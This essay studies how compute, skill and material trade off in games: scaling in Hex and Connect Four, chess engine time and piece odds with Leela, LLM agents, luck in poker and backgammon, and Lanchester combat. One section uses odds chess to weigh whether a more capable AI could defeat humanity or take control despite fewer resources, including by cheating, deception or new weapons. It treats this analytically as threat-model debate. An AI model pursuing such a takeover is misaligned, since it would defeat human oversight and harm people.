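In a game that has a best strategy, the straight lines must eventually level off. Jones could see where they did because an existing program, MoHex, plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. His best programs matched MoHex, and more compute did not raise their ratings further. The compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold with each step in board size, so the 9 × 9 board needed about 100,000 times as much as the 3 × 3 board. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros compared their programs with a perfect solver and excluded from the fit those that came within about ten points of it.

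On the plateau of perfect play, the compute exponent is zero. A perfect Hex player always wins when moving first, so two perfect players who alternate first moves each win half their games, even if one used ten times the compute. The plateau also limits how often slightly weaker players lose, since no opponent can expect to win more than 64% of games against a program 100 Elo points short of perfect play.

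In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers with small fixed budgets will catch up with those whose spending on compute keeps growing. They showed that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, but lasts on a measure that grows as a power of compute. They treated game performance as the second kind of measure.

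Whether extra compute seems to have decreasing value depends on the opponent. Suppose two Hex programs have 10 and 100 times the compute of a third. They beat the third in 95% and 99.7% of games, so they look almost equally good against it, but the stronger still beats the weaker in 95% of games. That advantage also disappears once both play perfectly. Extra compute therefore becomes less valuable after a certain point in a small game, but may keep its value for a long time in a game that is far from solved.

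### Training and playing

The exponents so far refer to training compute, but a program also uses compute during a game, when it searches ahead before each move. Jones varied this search from 1 to 512 positions and found that the two kinds of compute could replace each other. A program with ten times the training compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the playing compute to have the same rating, down to a minimum search of one position.

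A program with ten times the training can match an opponent with 15 times its playing compute. This is a break-even ratio between skill and numbers, if we think of training as producing skill and of playing compute as the resources committed to a particular game. If the training exponent is 1.25, the exponent for playing compute is 1.25 divided by the base-10 logarithm of 15, or about 1.06.

Jones had expected training compute to be much harder to replace. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to prepare the program for every position it might meet. However, a program is trained once and searches in every game, so training is the better use of compute for a program that will play many games.

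Network size also involves a trade-off during play, because a larger network can search fewer positions with the same compute. When Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four program the same playing compute, ratings rose with network size at first, but the largest networks gained less than this trend predicted. With more playing compute, the trend continued to larger sizes.

### When larger networks play worse

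Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, looked for the origin of these power laws in how often programs meet each position. Under Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies in many languages, the tenth most common item occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Positions in AlphaZero's games followed the same pattern, with an exponent between 0.8 and 1.0. This is probably because the game branches, so a few opening positions occur in almost every game and later positions are spread over a huge number of possibilities. Even programs that moved at random produced a similar pattern.

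According to one theory of language models, a network learns the most frequent tasks first, and a larger network learns more of them. Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in their programs, which judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, although the common ones come early in the game and are harder to calculate. When they changed how randomly the programs chose moves, the Zipf exponent and the exponent for network size changed together. But the theory's formula predicts no gain from larger networks when the Zipf exponent is 1 or less, so it does not explain the value of 0.88. Neumann and Gros acknowledged that a full explanation is still missing.

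In checkers and Oware, a game in which players capture each other's seeds, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Perfect play does not explain the fall in Oware, because programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings. In both games pieces leave the board, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. The largest Oware networks evaluated these late positions better than smaller networks did, but evaluated the openings worse. The improvement was worth less than the loss, since a short search can usually solve a late position.

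These results contradict the axiom that more effort always raises a contestant's chance of winning. A developer who doesn't know about the problem may spend more and get a weaker program, but one who does can avoid it by training a smaller network, so the best rating available never falls as the budget grows.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found a similar exception in video games. They trained agents on two single-player games, the shooting game Starpilot and the exploration game Craftax, and created contests by comparing two agents' scores on the same level. Ratings rose by 241 and 224 points respectively per tenfold increase in compute, which implies exponents of 0.60 and 0.56. These are close to the 0.55 of Connect Four, although the agents could not interfere with each other as board game players do.

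In Craftax, a larger network did better than a smaller one at one level of compute, worse at three times as much, and better again at ten times. Zheng and colleagues think the agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting them when they learned to enter a dungeon. The new skill replaced the old one, so the larger network's extra capacity did not help, and the smaller one could train more on the same compute.

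They also tested their lines on runs beyond the fitted range. With ten times the compute, the predictions were off by about 40 points, too high in one game and too low in the other. With a hundred times the compute, both predictions were about 80 points too high. An exponent fitted to small runs may therefore overstate the performance of large ones.

### Chess engines

People who test chess programs, or engines, measure almost the same thing when they report how many Elo points an engine gains from double the thinking time. Doubling a resource adds about 120r points, so dividing the gain by 120 gives the exponent r for playing compute.

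In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, two engines played copies of themselves with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34 points from successive doublings, while Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27. Stockfish's gains are probably uneven partly by chance, because each rating rests on only 1,000 to 2,750 games. Alsakka (2026) tested a much weaker program, a small neural network with a tree search like AlphaZero's. It gained about 55 points per doubling of the search, with no sign of levelling off at 12,800 simulated lines of play per move.

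Older figures come from the computer-chess forum TalkChess. In the discussion *Stockfish 8*, Kai Laskos estimated that doubling the time was worth about 90 points in games lasting a few minutes. The discussion *SMP SF Formula* includes a match from before Stockfish used neural networks, in which the engine on eight processor threads beat the same engine on one thread by 179 points, or about 60 per doubling of threads.

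| Engine and test | Elo points per doubling | Exponent | Extra compute that offsets a 100-point edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, double the time | 90 | 0.75 | 2.2 times |
| Older Stockfish, 1 to 8 threads | 60 | 0.49 | 3.2 times |
| Small network with tree search | 55 | 0.46 | 3.5 times |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5, 1 to 2 seconds | 55 | 0.46 | 3.5 times |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5, 8 to 16 seconds | 34 | 0.28 | 7.7 times |
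| Stockfish 14, average from 1 to 16 seconds | 28 | 0.24 | 11 times |

Komodo's falling gains mean that no single exponent describes the engine. In the ratio form, 2 seconds against 1 should give the same chances as 16 against 8, but Komodo's advantage shrank by more than a third. In a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass put the gain at about 70 points in the past and almost zero for the best engines today. He gave no measurements, and the short matches above show gains well above zero, but with engines now several versions old.

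Draws are the likely reason for the decline. In the Stockfish 8 thread, 85% of the 3,000 games in one match were draws. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, two strong engines draw more often as they improve, which leaves fewer games for the engine with more compute to win. Blass guessed that engines would gain more from speed if chess did not allow draws.

The exponent also depends heavily on how one counts draws. In a match against one thread, the eight-thread version won 476 games, lost 3 and drew 521. Counting a draw as half a win gives it a score of 74% and an exponent of about 0.5. Leaving out the draws gives odds of about 159 to 1 and an exponent of about 2.4, though with only three losses that figure is very rough. The one-thread version could often avoid losing but almost never won, so the choice of exponent depends on whether a draw is good enough for the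 weaker side.

Threads also allow a comparison of numbers with speed. In the Stockfish 8 match, two threads with half the time did 6 points worse than one thread with the full time, give or take 5. Two threads were therefore worth about as much as one thread running 1.9 times as fast. With eight threads, a poster in the other forum discussion expected a speedup of about six. Processors that search the same position repeat some of one another's work, and this waste grows with their number.

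### Language models

We found no published study that fits win rates between language models as a function of compute or of the number of agents on each side, though some studies record both ratings and compute. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) reports chess ratings for 39 language models and the average number of tokens (short pieces of text) each uses per turn. GPT-6 Astra used about half as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and had a rating 191 points higher. Among the ten highest-rated models, tokens per turn explain only about 13% of the variation in ratings.

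This does not mean that thinking longer is useless, because the models also differ in skill. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which compares language-model agents' ratings in ten board games with their token use and costs, has the same limitation. Estimating an exponent would require running the same model with different token limits and having the versions play one another, as chess testers do with time limits.

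Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, came closest to this. They gave four AI agents 14 open-ended, numerically scored problems, such as scheduling jobs or speeding up code. Each agent worked on each problem in five separate sessions of up to 100 million tokens. They recorded the agent's best solution so far at each stage and counted the better of two solutions as the winner.

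One point of comparison for the agents is a method that makes many independent attempts and keeps the best. The random-draws model describes this method exactly. If ties are impossible, the best of n attempts beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), whatever the distribution of scores. Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 Elo points, and the exponent in the contest success function is 1.

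Several agents did better than this at first, because they could learn from earlier attempts in the same session. Their gains then slowed, and by the largest budgets all four were gaining fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase on average. Liu and colleagues suggested that an agent commits to an approach early and finds it increasingly hard to abandon. In a simple model of this process, a session with twice the budget eventually wins only half the time, so the exponent falls to zero.

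On one packing problem, an agent's gains fell below the 400-point line after about 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues predicted that three parallel sessions would do best with a budget of 100 million. With the same total compute, three sessions beat a single long one by 264 points, an 82% chance of a better solution, and beat ten short ones by 355 points, or 89%. At an exponent of 1, splitting the budget into three sessions instead of running one was therefore equivalent to giving the single session about 4.6 times the compute.

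The result also gives an exponent of 1 for the number of agents. If K agents work independently and submit the best of their solutions, their odds of beating one such agent are K to 1. This requires a reliable way to recognise the best solution, which the automatic score provided in these tasks. In a game against an opponent, nobody scores the moves before they are played, and copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Both problems would reduce the value of extra agents by an unknown amount.

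## Chess with material odds

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, which sets skill against resources. The players agree on the handicap before the game, so the results avoid the bias in battle records that comes from commanders choosing when to fight. Before numerical ratings existed, chess players graded amateurs by the odds they needed for an even game against a master, which is a break-even ratio measured in pieces. A "rook player" was an amateur who needed the master to start without a rook.

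### Converting pieces into rating points

A piece's value in Elo points is the rating difference at which two players score equally when the stronger one plays without that piece. If the stronger player is rated D points higher and the missing piece is worth V, the stronger player's odds of winning are 10^((D − V)/400) to 1.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who co-wrote the chess engine Komodo, estimated in 2008 how many rating points a knight is worth. He was rated about 2,400 and broke even at knight odds with students rated about 1,800, so the knight was worth about 600 points at that level. His estimates for other levels were looser.

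| Player who receives the knight | Player who can give it and break even | Value of the knight | Giver's odds without the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,100 | 200 points | 3 to 1 |
| 1,100 | 1,400 | 300 | 6 to 1 |
| 1,400 | 1,800 | 400 | 10 to 1 |
| 1,800 | 2,400 | 600 | 32 to 1 |
| about 2,400 | about 3,400 | about 1,000 | 316 to 1 |

Kaufman reasoned that weaker players are more likely to blunder away a piece or more, so starting without a knight matters less. Between average eight-year-olds, he thought the knight might be worth 50 rating points.

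A piece therefore can't be worth a fixed amount of skill. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo give the expected score as a logistic function of material advantage, which is Hirshleifer's difference form with pieces in place of effort. The slope depends on the players' ratings. By Kaufman's figures, if a knight counts as three pawns, each extra pawn multiplies the odds by about 1.5 for players rated around 1,000 and by about 3.2 for players rated around 2,100. A perfect player with an extra knight would presumably always win, however skilled the opponent.

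Kaufman's 2024 estimates, for games with 10 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move, follow the same pattern. A pawn is worth about 70 rating points when a player rated 1,600 gives it up and 300 when Magnus Carlsen, rated about 2,900, does. The smallest handicap on his list, always letting the weaker player move first, is worth 18 to 27 points for players rated between 1,600 and 2,000. A 10% edge in skill, or 17 points, roughly offsets the first move. A player rated 1,600 would have to be about 1.5 times as skilled as the opponent to offset giving up a pawn.

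Ordinary games suggest much lower values. In *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, Pav (2025) predicted the winners of about four million games on the chess server Lichess from the differences in the players' ratings and in the number of each type of piece. Early in the game, a knight was worth about 100 points, a rook 175 and a queen 375. When Pav instead removed pieces from the starting position and had the engine Stockfish play itself, the values were about 250, 333 and 460. He suggested that the difference might come from bias in his sample of human positions or from Stockfish making better use of extra material, but he left the question open.

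Chess for All Ages' *A Pawn Equals 200 Rating Points* (2013) quotes Kaufman on a likely source of bias in estimating a piece's value from ordinary games. A player who is ahead in material has sometimes outplayed the opponent, but sometimes the opponent has sacrificed the material for another advantage. Sacrifices make a piece look less valuable than it is. Odds games give a better measurement because the player missing the piece gets nothing in return.

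### Engines against masters

The early matches used small handicaps. In March 2007 the engine Rybka beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest while giving up a different pawn in each game. A year later it gave another grandmaster, Roman Dzindzichashvili, a pawn and the first move, and they drew 4–4. But in June 2008 Rybka gave up a knight and lost 4–0 to John Meyer, a FIDE Master, a title two ranks below grandmaster that requires a rating of 2,300.

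In 2016 Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, giving him a different handicap in each game, worth about a pawn or a few moves. Komodo drew three and won one. In November 2020 it beat Nakamura while two pawns down.

Most later matches used larger handicaps, and developers eventually trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself, for these handicaps. The table gives each player's time for the whole game plus the time added per move.

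| Date | Engine and handicap | Opponent | Time | Games | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Komodo, knight | Grandmaster David Smerdon | 15 min + 10 s | 6 | 1–5 |
| July 2021 | Komodo Dragon, knight | Grandmaster Anthony Wirig | 15 min + 10 s | 9 | 3–6 |
| January 2022 | Komodo Dragon, knight | Grandmasters Eugene Perelshteyn and Ben Finegold | 15 min + 10 s | 6 each | 2–4 against each |
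| March 2024 | Leela, knight | Grandmaster David Navara | 3 min + 1 s to 5 min + 3 s | 10 | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Leela, knight | Grandmaster Awonder Liang, about 2,670 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 14 | 9½–4½ |
| From February 2025 | Leela, rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2,714 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 59 | 44½–14½ |
| November 2025 | Leela, rook | 17 players, average 2,166 | 90 min + 30 s | 31 | 22–9 |
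| March 2026 | Leela, queen for knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, over 2,700 in blitz | 3 min + 1 s | 34 | 14–20 |
| March 2026 | Leela, queen for knight | International Master Felix Xie | 3 min + 1 s | 57 | 32–25 |

The two results with rook odds come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), in which Kaufman described a classical event with prize money, played in person by people who could not cheat. Leela moved at blitz speed on one graphics card while playing up to 12 games at once. Its results in Jerusalem correspond to a rating of 2,321, and its blitz results to 2,909. Kaufman concluded that classical time limits improve human play by about 600 points, slightly more than the usual estimate of 500.

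Time may account for less than the full 600 points. Leela's performance in Jerusalem rose to 2,417 against the titled players, partly because it accepts early draws, which weaker players are happy to take and stronger players refuse. The blitz opponents were hundreds of points stronger than those titled players, so some of the difference may come from the opposition instead of the clock. Many of the Jerusalem players were also teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength.

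Kaufman put the break-even rating in classical chess at about 2,400 for rook odds and 2,600 for knight odds. The knight-odds figure is based on little data, though Leela won both of its knight-odds games in Jerusalem and beat the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, rated about 2,470, in a classical game in 2025. For blitz games of 5 minutes plus 3 seconds a move, Kaufman estimated in March 2025 that a player would need a Lichess rating of about 3,200 to break even at knight odds, 3,050 at rook odds and 2,550 at queen odds. Carlsen's Lichess rating was 3,131, so by this estimate he would lose a knight-odds match against Leela.

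The queen-for-knight games in the table, in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponent a knight, come from a public challenge. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at 3 minutes with no added time or an equivalent limit, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters then played more than 400 games, and only Xiong won the prize, after a losing first day. Kaufman expected Leela's results to decline noticeably with every added minute or second. A challenge at odds of two knights, which he considered a slightly larger handicap, began on 21 March 2026.

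### Playing a lost position against a human

The engines improved at odds chess faster than at ordinary chess. Early in 2024, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* predicted that Leela, starting without a rook, would play rapid games at a FIDE rating of 2,300 to 2,500. By the end of 2025 it was close to that level in games against humans with 90 minutes per player. The improvement came partly from better training and search and partly from dropping an assumption.

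A standard engine assumes that the opponent will find the best reply to every move. This works well in an even position, but a side that starts without a rook loses against perfect play, so the engine can only choose the move that delays the loss longest. Suppose one move gives up another rook, after which a human fails to win 2% of the time. Another move allows a hidden checkmate that the human finds 70% of the time, and otherwise leads to an even game. A standard engine gives up the rook, because the other move loses at once to the best reply. But against this human, the risky move has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, while giving up the rook has an expected score of at most 2%.

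In the forum discussion *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman defended risking checkmate instead of giving up a rook, arguing that losing the rook was like resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler attributed Leela's results to a setting called contempt, which turned out to suit odds chess. With odds, he wrote, playing the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, and the engine often has to accept a worse position, such as by losing a few more pawns, to create winning chances.

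Leela plays much better than Stockfish at queen odds. In titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, Stockfish, which had never trained on such positions, could not reliably beat a player rated only about 1,100 at those odds. Against Leela, according to Kaufman, a human needs a rating of about 2,400, close to international master strength, to break even at queen odds in blitz. Even if more thinking time accounts for 600 points of that difference, several hundred remain.

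Leela's style depends on human mistakes. Every player who beat it at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97%, by a Lichess measure that compares moves with Stockfish's. Some players who lost reached 90–92%. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious error by its opponent left the game close. A participant in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) noted that Leela plays the trickiest move instead of the strongest, and doubted that this would work as well against other engines. Like that of the agents trained against StarCraft's scripts, Leela's success may therefore depend partly on the kind of opponent it faces.

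### What odds games imply about more capable AI

Writers on AI have used these games to ask whether a very intelligent system could defeat humanity despite starting with far fewer resources. titotal objected to assuming that it would find a perfect plan, since the same reasoning would imply that Stockfish could obviously win at queen odds. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reaches a similar conclusion by arithmetic. It rates the engine AlphaZero at 3,500 and values a pawn at 200 rating points, so AlphaZero without its queen should play at about 1,500 and a grandmaster should beat it easily.

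The arithmetic converts material into rating points at the same rate at every level and doesn't account for training for odds play. Leela without its queen plays at about 2,400 in blitz, some 900 points above the prediction. A strong grandmaster would still be the favourite against it, but a player rated 2,000 would usually lose, even though the prediction favours that player too.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses chess to argue the other way. Stockfish does not understand every position better than every human, yet its rating of 3,700 implies odds of about 100 to 1 in its favor against Carlsen at his peak. Similarly, an AI might win a fight for control of the future without surpassing people in every field. Leela's victories over top-50 grandmasters while playing without a rook support this more strongly than Stockfish's rating, because they show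 skill making up for a large material deficit.

Skill can make up for a large material deficit in chess, but only up to a limit. Leela beats nearly everyone in blitz when it starts without a rook, but a good international master can beat it when it starts without its queen. The essays that relied on Stockfish were right that a limit exists but put it in the wrong place, and it moved by hundreds of points once people trained an engine to play with missing material. The limit also depends on the weaker player, since a material advantage that is decisive for a master is of almost no use to a child.

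How far this applies to other conflicts depends on the rules. Clancy suggested on the Effective Altruism Forum that chess may leave too little room for radically new ideas, and that superior intelligence might count for more in Go, which has more possible strategies. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, the LessWrong copy of titotal's essay, argued that chess is nearly as limited as noughts and crosses, whereas the wider world is so far beyond human ability that even a small advantage in intelligence is probably decisive. Another replied that people act under great uncertainty and that the effects of their actions add up smoothly. Neither commenter offered data. Complexity alone does not make a small edge decisive. No human has come close to mastering chess, yet a 10% edge in it compensates for conceding little more than the first move.

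An AI outside chess could also break rules that bind a chess engine, for example by cheating or inventing a new weapon, so odds games may understate the value of capability. But other rules of chess make odds games understate the value of resources. Each side moves one piece per turn, however many it has, so extra pieces sit idle like the soldiers behind the line in Lanchester's ancient battles. Neither side receives reinforcements, so one blundered rook cancels the whole handicap, while an army with reserves could replace its losses. In a longer conflict, a capable side could also gather resources, which chess does not allow.

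Both chess players can see every piece, so a human loses only by miscalculating, whereas Deitchman's regulars lost because they could not see their enemy. Hidden information would give a more capable side new ways to deceive, but it would also prevent the exact calculation that engines rely on.

Leela also had an unusual amount of practice. By December 2025 its odds programs had played more than a million games, and they could lose without consequence. A system in a real conflict might have no chance to rehearse against the same opponent. The speed of events would also matter, because in chess the time available changed the human side's results by about as much as a knight does at Kaufman's own level.

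## Luck as a ceiling on skill in poker, backgammon and simulated gunfights

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so the stronger player wins most games between unequal opponents. In poker and backgammon, a beginner can beat an expert in a single game, however good the expert is. This kind of luck limits the value of an advantage in skill or resources in the same way.

### Chance, draws and simplicity

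Chance in the rules is only one reason a better player may win little more often than a worse one. Frequent draws have a similar effect, as in matches between strong chess engines. A game can also be so simple that all good players play it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses. *Ludometrics* (2018) therefore objects to ranking games on a single scale from luck to skill. Noughts and crosses has little of either, chess has a lot of skill and little luck, slot machines have a lot of luck and little skill, and poker has a lot of both.

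The simplest model of luck supposes that a coin flip decides a share L of contests and skill decides the rest. If the better side wins a contest of skill with probability q, its overall chance of winning is

p = L/2 + (1 − L)q

A perfect player has q = 1 and wins 1 − L/2 of the time, so if coin flips decide half of all contests, nobody can win more than 75%. The table also shows how coin flips affect a Hex program with ten times its opponent's compute, which would win 95% of games without them.

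| Share of coin flips | Best possible win rate | Elo lead with the same win rate | Win rate with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 511 points | 90% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 338 | 84% |
| 50% | 75% | 191 | 72% |
| 85% | 57.5% | 53 | 57% |

Coin flips cap the win rate in this model, however large a side's advantage. In the ratio form with a low decisiveness r, resources count for little, but a side with enough of them still wins almost every time. Coin flips also raise the weaker side's chances. A side with a 10% edge in skill and half its opponent's resources wins 35% of the time at r = 1, and 43% if coin flips decide half the contests.

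Draws lead to the same formula if a draw counts as half a win. When a share d of games are drawn, the best possible score is 1 − d/2. In the match between Stockfish on eight threads and Stockfish on one thread, draws limited the score to about 74%, and the eight-thread version almost reached that limit.

Draws hide skill less than coin flips do, because a draw adds no luck. A side that has a 50% chance of winning each game and otherwise draws will win a five-game series 97% of the time, since the series is level only if all five games are draws. A side that wins 75% of games and loses 25% has the same average score but wins a best-of-five series only 90% of the time.

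Playing more games does not separate players by skill when the game is too simple. Two players who both play perfectly remain equal over a million games, whatever their other abilities. The University at Buffalo lecture notes count skill in steps of 200 Elo points, each of which gives the stronger player an expected score of about 76%. A simple game has room for few such steps, whereas in chess the notes place computers four steps above the best humans.

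### Measuring luck in real games

Many countries ban or restrict games that depend predominantly on chance, so courts need a way to measure the role of chance in a game. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, proposed using the spread of players' Elo ratings, which they calculated from records of game results. If luck decided everything, all players would end up with about the same rating.

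The benchmark for a game that is half luck is a set of 4.25 million chess games in which half the results were replaced with random ones. The table covers players with at least 25 matches. Its last column gives the number of matches after which a player one standard deviation better than the opponent has a more than 75% chance of having won the majority.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Better player's chance in one match | Matches needed |
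|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 points | 83% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Chess with half the results random | 45 | 56% | 27 |
| Skat (a German card game) | 29 | 54% | 65 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 23 | 53% | 105 |

A poker match here is a small tournament in which two players start with equal chips and play until one has them all. Duersch and colleagues had to replace about three quarters of the chess results with coin flips to make the spread of chess ratings as narrow as that of poker ratings.

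The spread of ratings depends on how much the players differ in skill as well as on luck, so that comparison does not show that luck decides three quarters of poker matches. Ratings for adults playing noughts and crosses would have almost no spread, although the game involves no luck.

The Elo formula also puts no ceiling below 100% on the better player's chance of winning, so it fits poorly when a game has one. Duersch and colleagues simulated a game in which a coin flip decides half the matches and the better player always wins the rest. The better player therefore wins 75% of matches against any opponent, but the fitted ratings give a player from the top 1% a 94.9% chance against one from the bottom 1%. Elo multiplies odds, so if A is a 3 to 1 favorite over B, and B is a 3 to 1 favorite over C, it makes A a 9 to 1 favorite over C. In this game, A's odds against C are still 3 to 1.

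They also estimate that about 85% of the results in such a simulated game would have to be random to match poker's spread, but this estimate has the same problem. The better player would then win at most 57.5% of matches, yet the poker ratings imply that a player from the top 1% beats one from the bottom 1% in 66.9% of matches. Comparing actual results between very unequal players would show whether poker has a ceiling and, if so, where it is.

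Another approach is to account for luck directly. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) proposes correcting Elo ratings for the deal. It criticizes Duersch and colleagues for ignoring the cards each player received and for using a fairly small set of Skat games. Borm and van der Genugten, whose work both papers describe, compared real players with an imaginary one who knows in advance which cards will come. The gap between them shows how much the cards determine the result, but researchers have been able to calculate it only for simplified versions of poker.

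### Backgammon and match length

Backgammon players compete in matches to a fixed number of points, and the rating formula of the First Internet Backgammon Server (FIBS) includes that number. freerangestats.info's *Simulating backgammon players' Elo ratings* (2015) quotes the formula from the server. If a player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's and the match is to N points, the player's chance of winning is

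p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√N/2000))

A backgammon player with a 200-point rating lead wins a one-point match 56% of the time and a 25-point match 76% of the time. The rating formula multiplies the lead by √N/2000, where N is the match length in points. This factor is 1/400 in a 25-point match, the same as in chess, and a fifth of that in a one-point match.

The square root would make sense if a match consisted of N independent games of equal value. The better player's average lead would grow in proportion to N and the random variation in proportion to √N, so the ratio of lead to random variation would grow as √N. But backgammon has a doubling cube, which lets a player offer to double the stakes of a game, so a match to 25 points may end after far fewer than 25 games. This is the reason given on freerangestats.info for doubting that the square root has a strong theoretical basis.

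Match results suggest that the FIBS formula exaggerates the effect of match length. OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference* covers 3.3 million matches of 1 to 13 points and uses a performance rating based on players' mistakes. Players with a 10-point advantage in that rating won between 59.7% and 73.4% of matches, depending on length. If those figures are for the shortest and longest matches, the formula overestimates the stronger player's chances in the longest, predicting about 80% for a player who wins 59.7% of one-point matches.

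Luck does not seem to put a low ceiling on skill in backgammon. According to freerangestats.info's *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016), a master beats a beginner in about 75% of one-point matches and in nearly 100% of matches to 11 points or more. In the coin-flip model, a 75% win rate means that luck decides at most half of one-point matches.

In *Backgammon Galaxy's New Rating System*, Olsen explains that the website Backgammon Galaxy gives match winners 50% more rating points if they also made fewer errors than their opponents. Because an error rate draws on every decision in a match, it should measure skill in fewer matches than wins and losses do.

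### How many poker hands it takes

Duersch and colleagues cite two estimates for poker. Fiedler and Rock found that skill begins to dominate chance after about 750 hands of online play. Potter van Loon and colleagues simulated players from the top 1% and the bottom 1%, and found that the better player had a more than 75% chance of being ahead after about 1,500 hands.

A 75% chance of being ahead is weak evidence of skill. If an edge is δ per hand and the standard deviation of a hand's result is σ, the number of hands after which the average lead is z standard deviations above zero is

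n = (zσ/δ)²

A 75% chance of being ahead corresponds to z = 0.67, and a 97.5% chance to z = 1.96. Reaching a 97.5% chance therefore takes about 8.4 times as many hands, or roughly 12,700 for players as far apart in skill as those in the simulation. If the gap were half as large, it would take about 51,000. These figures assume that hands are independent.

Small edges can still support a career because, as Duersch and colleagues point out, online professionals play for many hours a day, often several matches at once. They also found that a poker player's past results help predict the next one. A link at least this strong would appear by chance alone less than once in 1,000 times, but past results account for only about 0.1% of the variation in single-match results.

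### Repetition

Repeating a contest reduces the effect of luck. A side with a 55% chance of winning a single contest has an 84% chance of winning a best of 101. The table gives the chances for other series and starting points.

| Chance in one contest | Best of 3 | Best of 11 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4% (10% edge in skill, equal resources) | 54% | 56% | 68% | 93% |
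| 55% | 57% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 75% (perfect player, half coin flips) | 84% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 35% (10% edge in skill, half the resources, r = 1) | 29% | 16% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

A ceiling on the win rate in one contest therefore does not cap the win rate in a long series. Repetition makes the curve steeper around the break-even ratio but does not move that ratio, since a side with exactly a 50% chance in one contest also has a 50% chance in the series. Between nearly equal sides, a best of 101 has about eight times the decisiveness of a single contest, provided that each side commits the same resources every time.

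Repeating the contest hurts a skilled side that is below the break-even ratio, as the last row of the table shows. Its best chance is a single contest, where luck matters most. A less skilled side with two or ten times its opponent's resources should prefer a long series.

These figures assume that the contests are independent. Suppose instead that a side keeps the same plan throughout, and that the plan is equally likely to suit the opponent, giving a 65% chance in each contest, or not, giving 45%. The side's average chance in one contest is still 55%. But in a best of 101 it wins almost certainly if the plan suits the opponent and 16% of the time if it does not, an average of about 58%, compared with 84% if the contests were independent. Longer series would bring the average closer to 50%, because repetition cannot remove luck that affects every contest in the same way.

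The same game can be mostly chance or mostly skill, depending on how many repetitions count as one contest. German courts treat Skat as a game of skill when a tournament repeats it at least 36 times, while the online matches that Duersch and colleagues analysed had only 3 to 12 repetitions.

### The gunfight at the OK Corral

A battle also consists of many small chance events, since each casualty is partly a matter of luck. Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, studied a random version of the square law in which fighters die one at a time. If A fighters with effectiveness α face B fighters with effectiveness β, the next casualty is on side A with probability

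βB / (αA + βB)

and otherwise on side B. The fight continues until one side has nobody left. When all the fighters are equally effective, mathematicians call this the OK Corral model, after the gunfight in Tombstone, Arizona, in 1881.

According to *On death processes and urn models* (2011), Williams and McIlroy analysed the average number of survivors, and Kingman found how the number of survivors varies in large fights. Kingman and Volkov then derived an exact formula for it, using a known problem about drawing balls from an urn. *On Sampling without replacement and OK-Corral urn models* (2010) covers fights between sides with unequal firepower. Kearney and Martin point out that earlier work on Lanchester's square law had solved the same problem.

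Exact formulas take a lot of computation for large armies, but there is a simple approximation. Side A's chance of winning is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of

θ = ½(αA² − βB²) / √((α²A³ + β²B³)/3)

The numerator is half the quantity that stays constant in Lanchester's deterministic battle, so the break-even ratio is the same as before. The denominator measures luck. For 12 fighters against 10 of equal quality, θ is 0.73 and the larger side wins 77% of the time, which agrees with the exact result. The approximation is less accurate when a small side has better fighters. For 12 against 8 who are twice as effective, it gives the 12 a 60% chance of winning, while the exact figure is 57.5%.

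### Why large battles leave less room for luck

Each casualty moves the difference in strength, αA² − βB², up or down, but the average change is zero. For two equal armies of N fighters, each change is roughly proportional to N, and so is the number of casualties. The random changes partly cancel out, so their total grows as N × √N, or N^1.5. If one side has g extra fighters, they add about 2gN to the difference in strength, so g only has to grow in proportion to √N to matter as much as luck.

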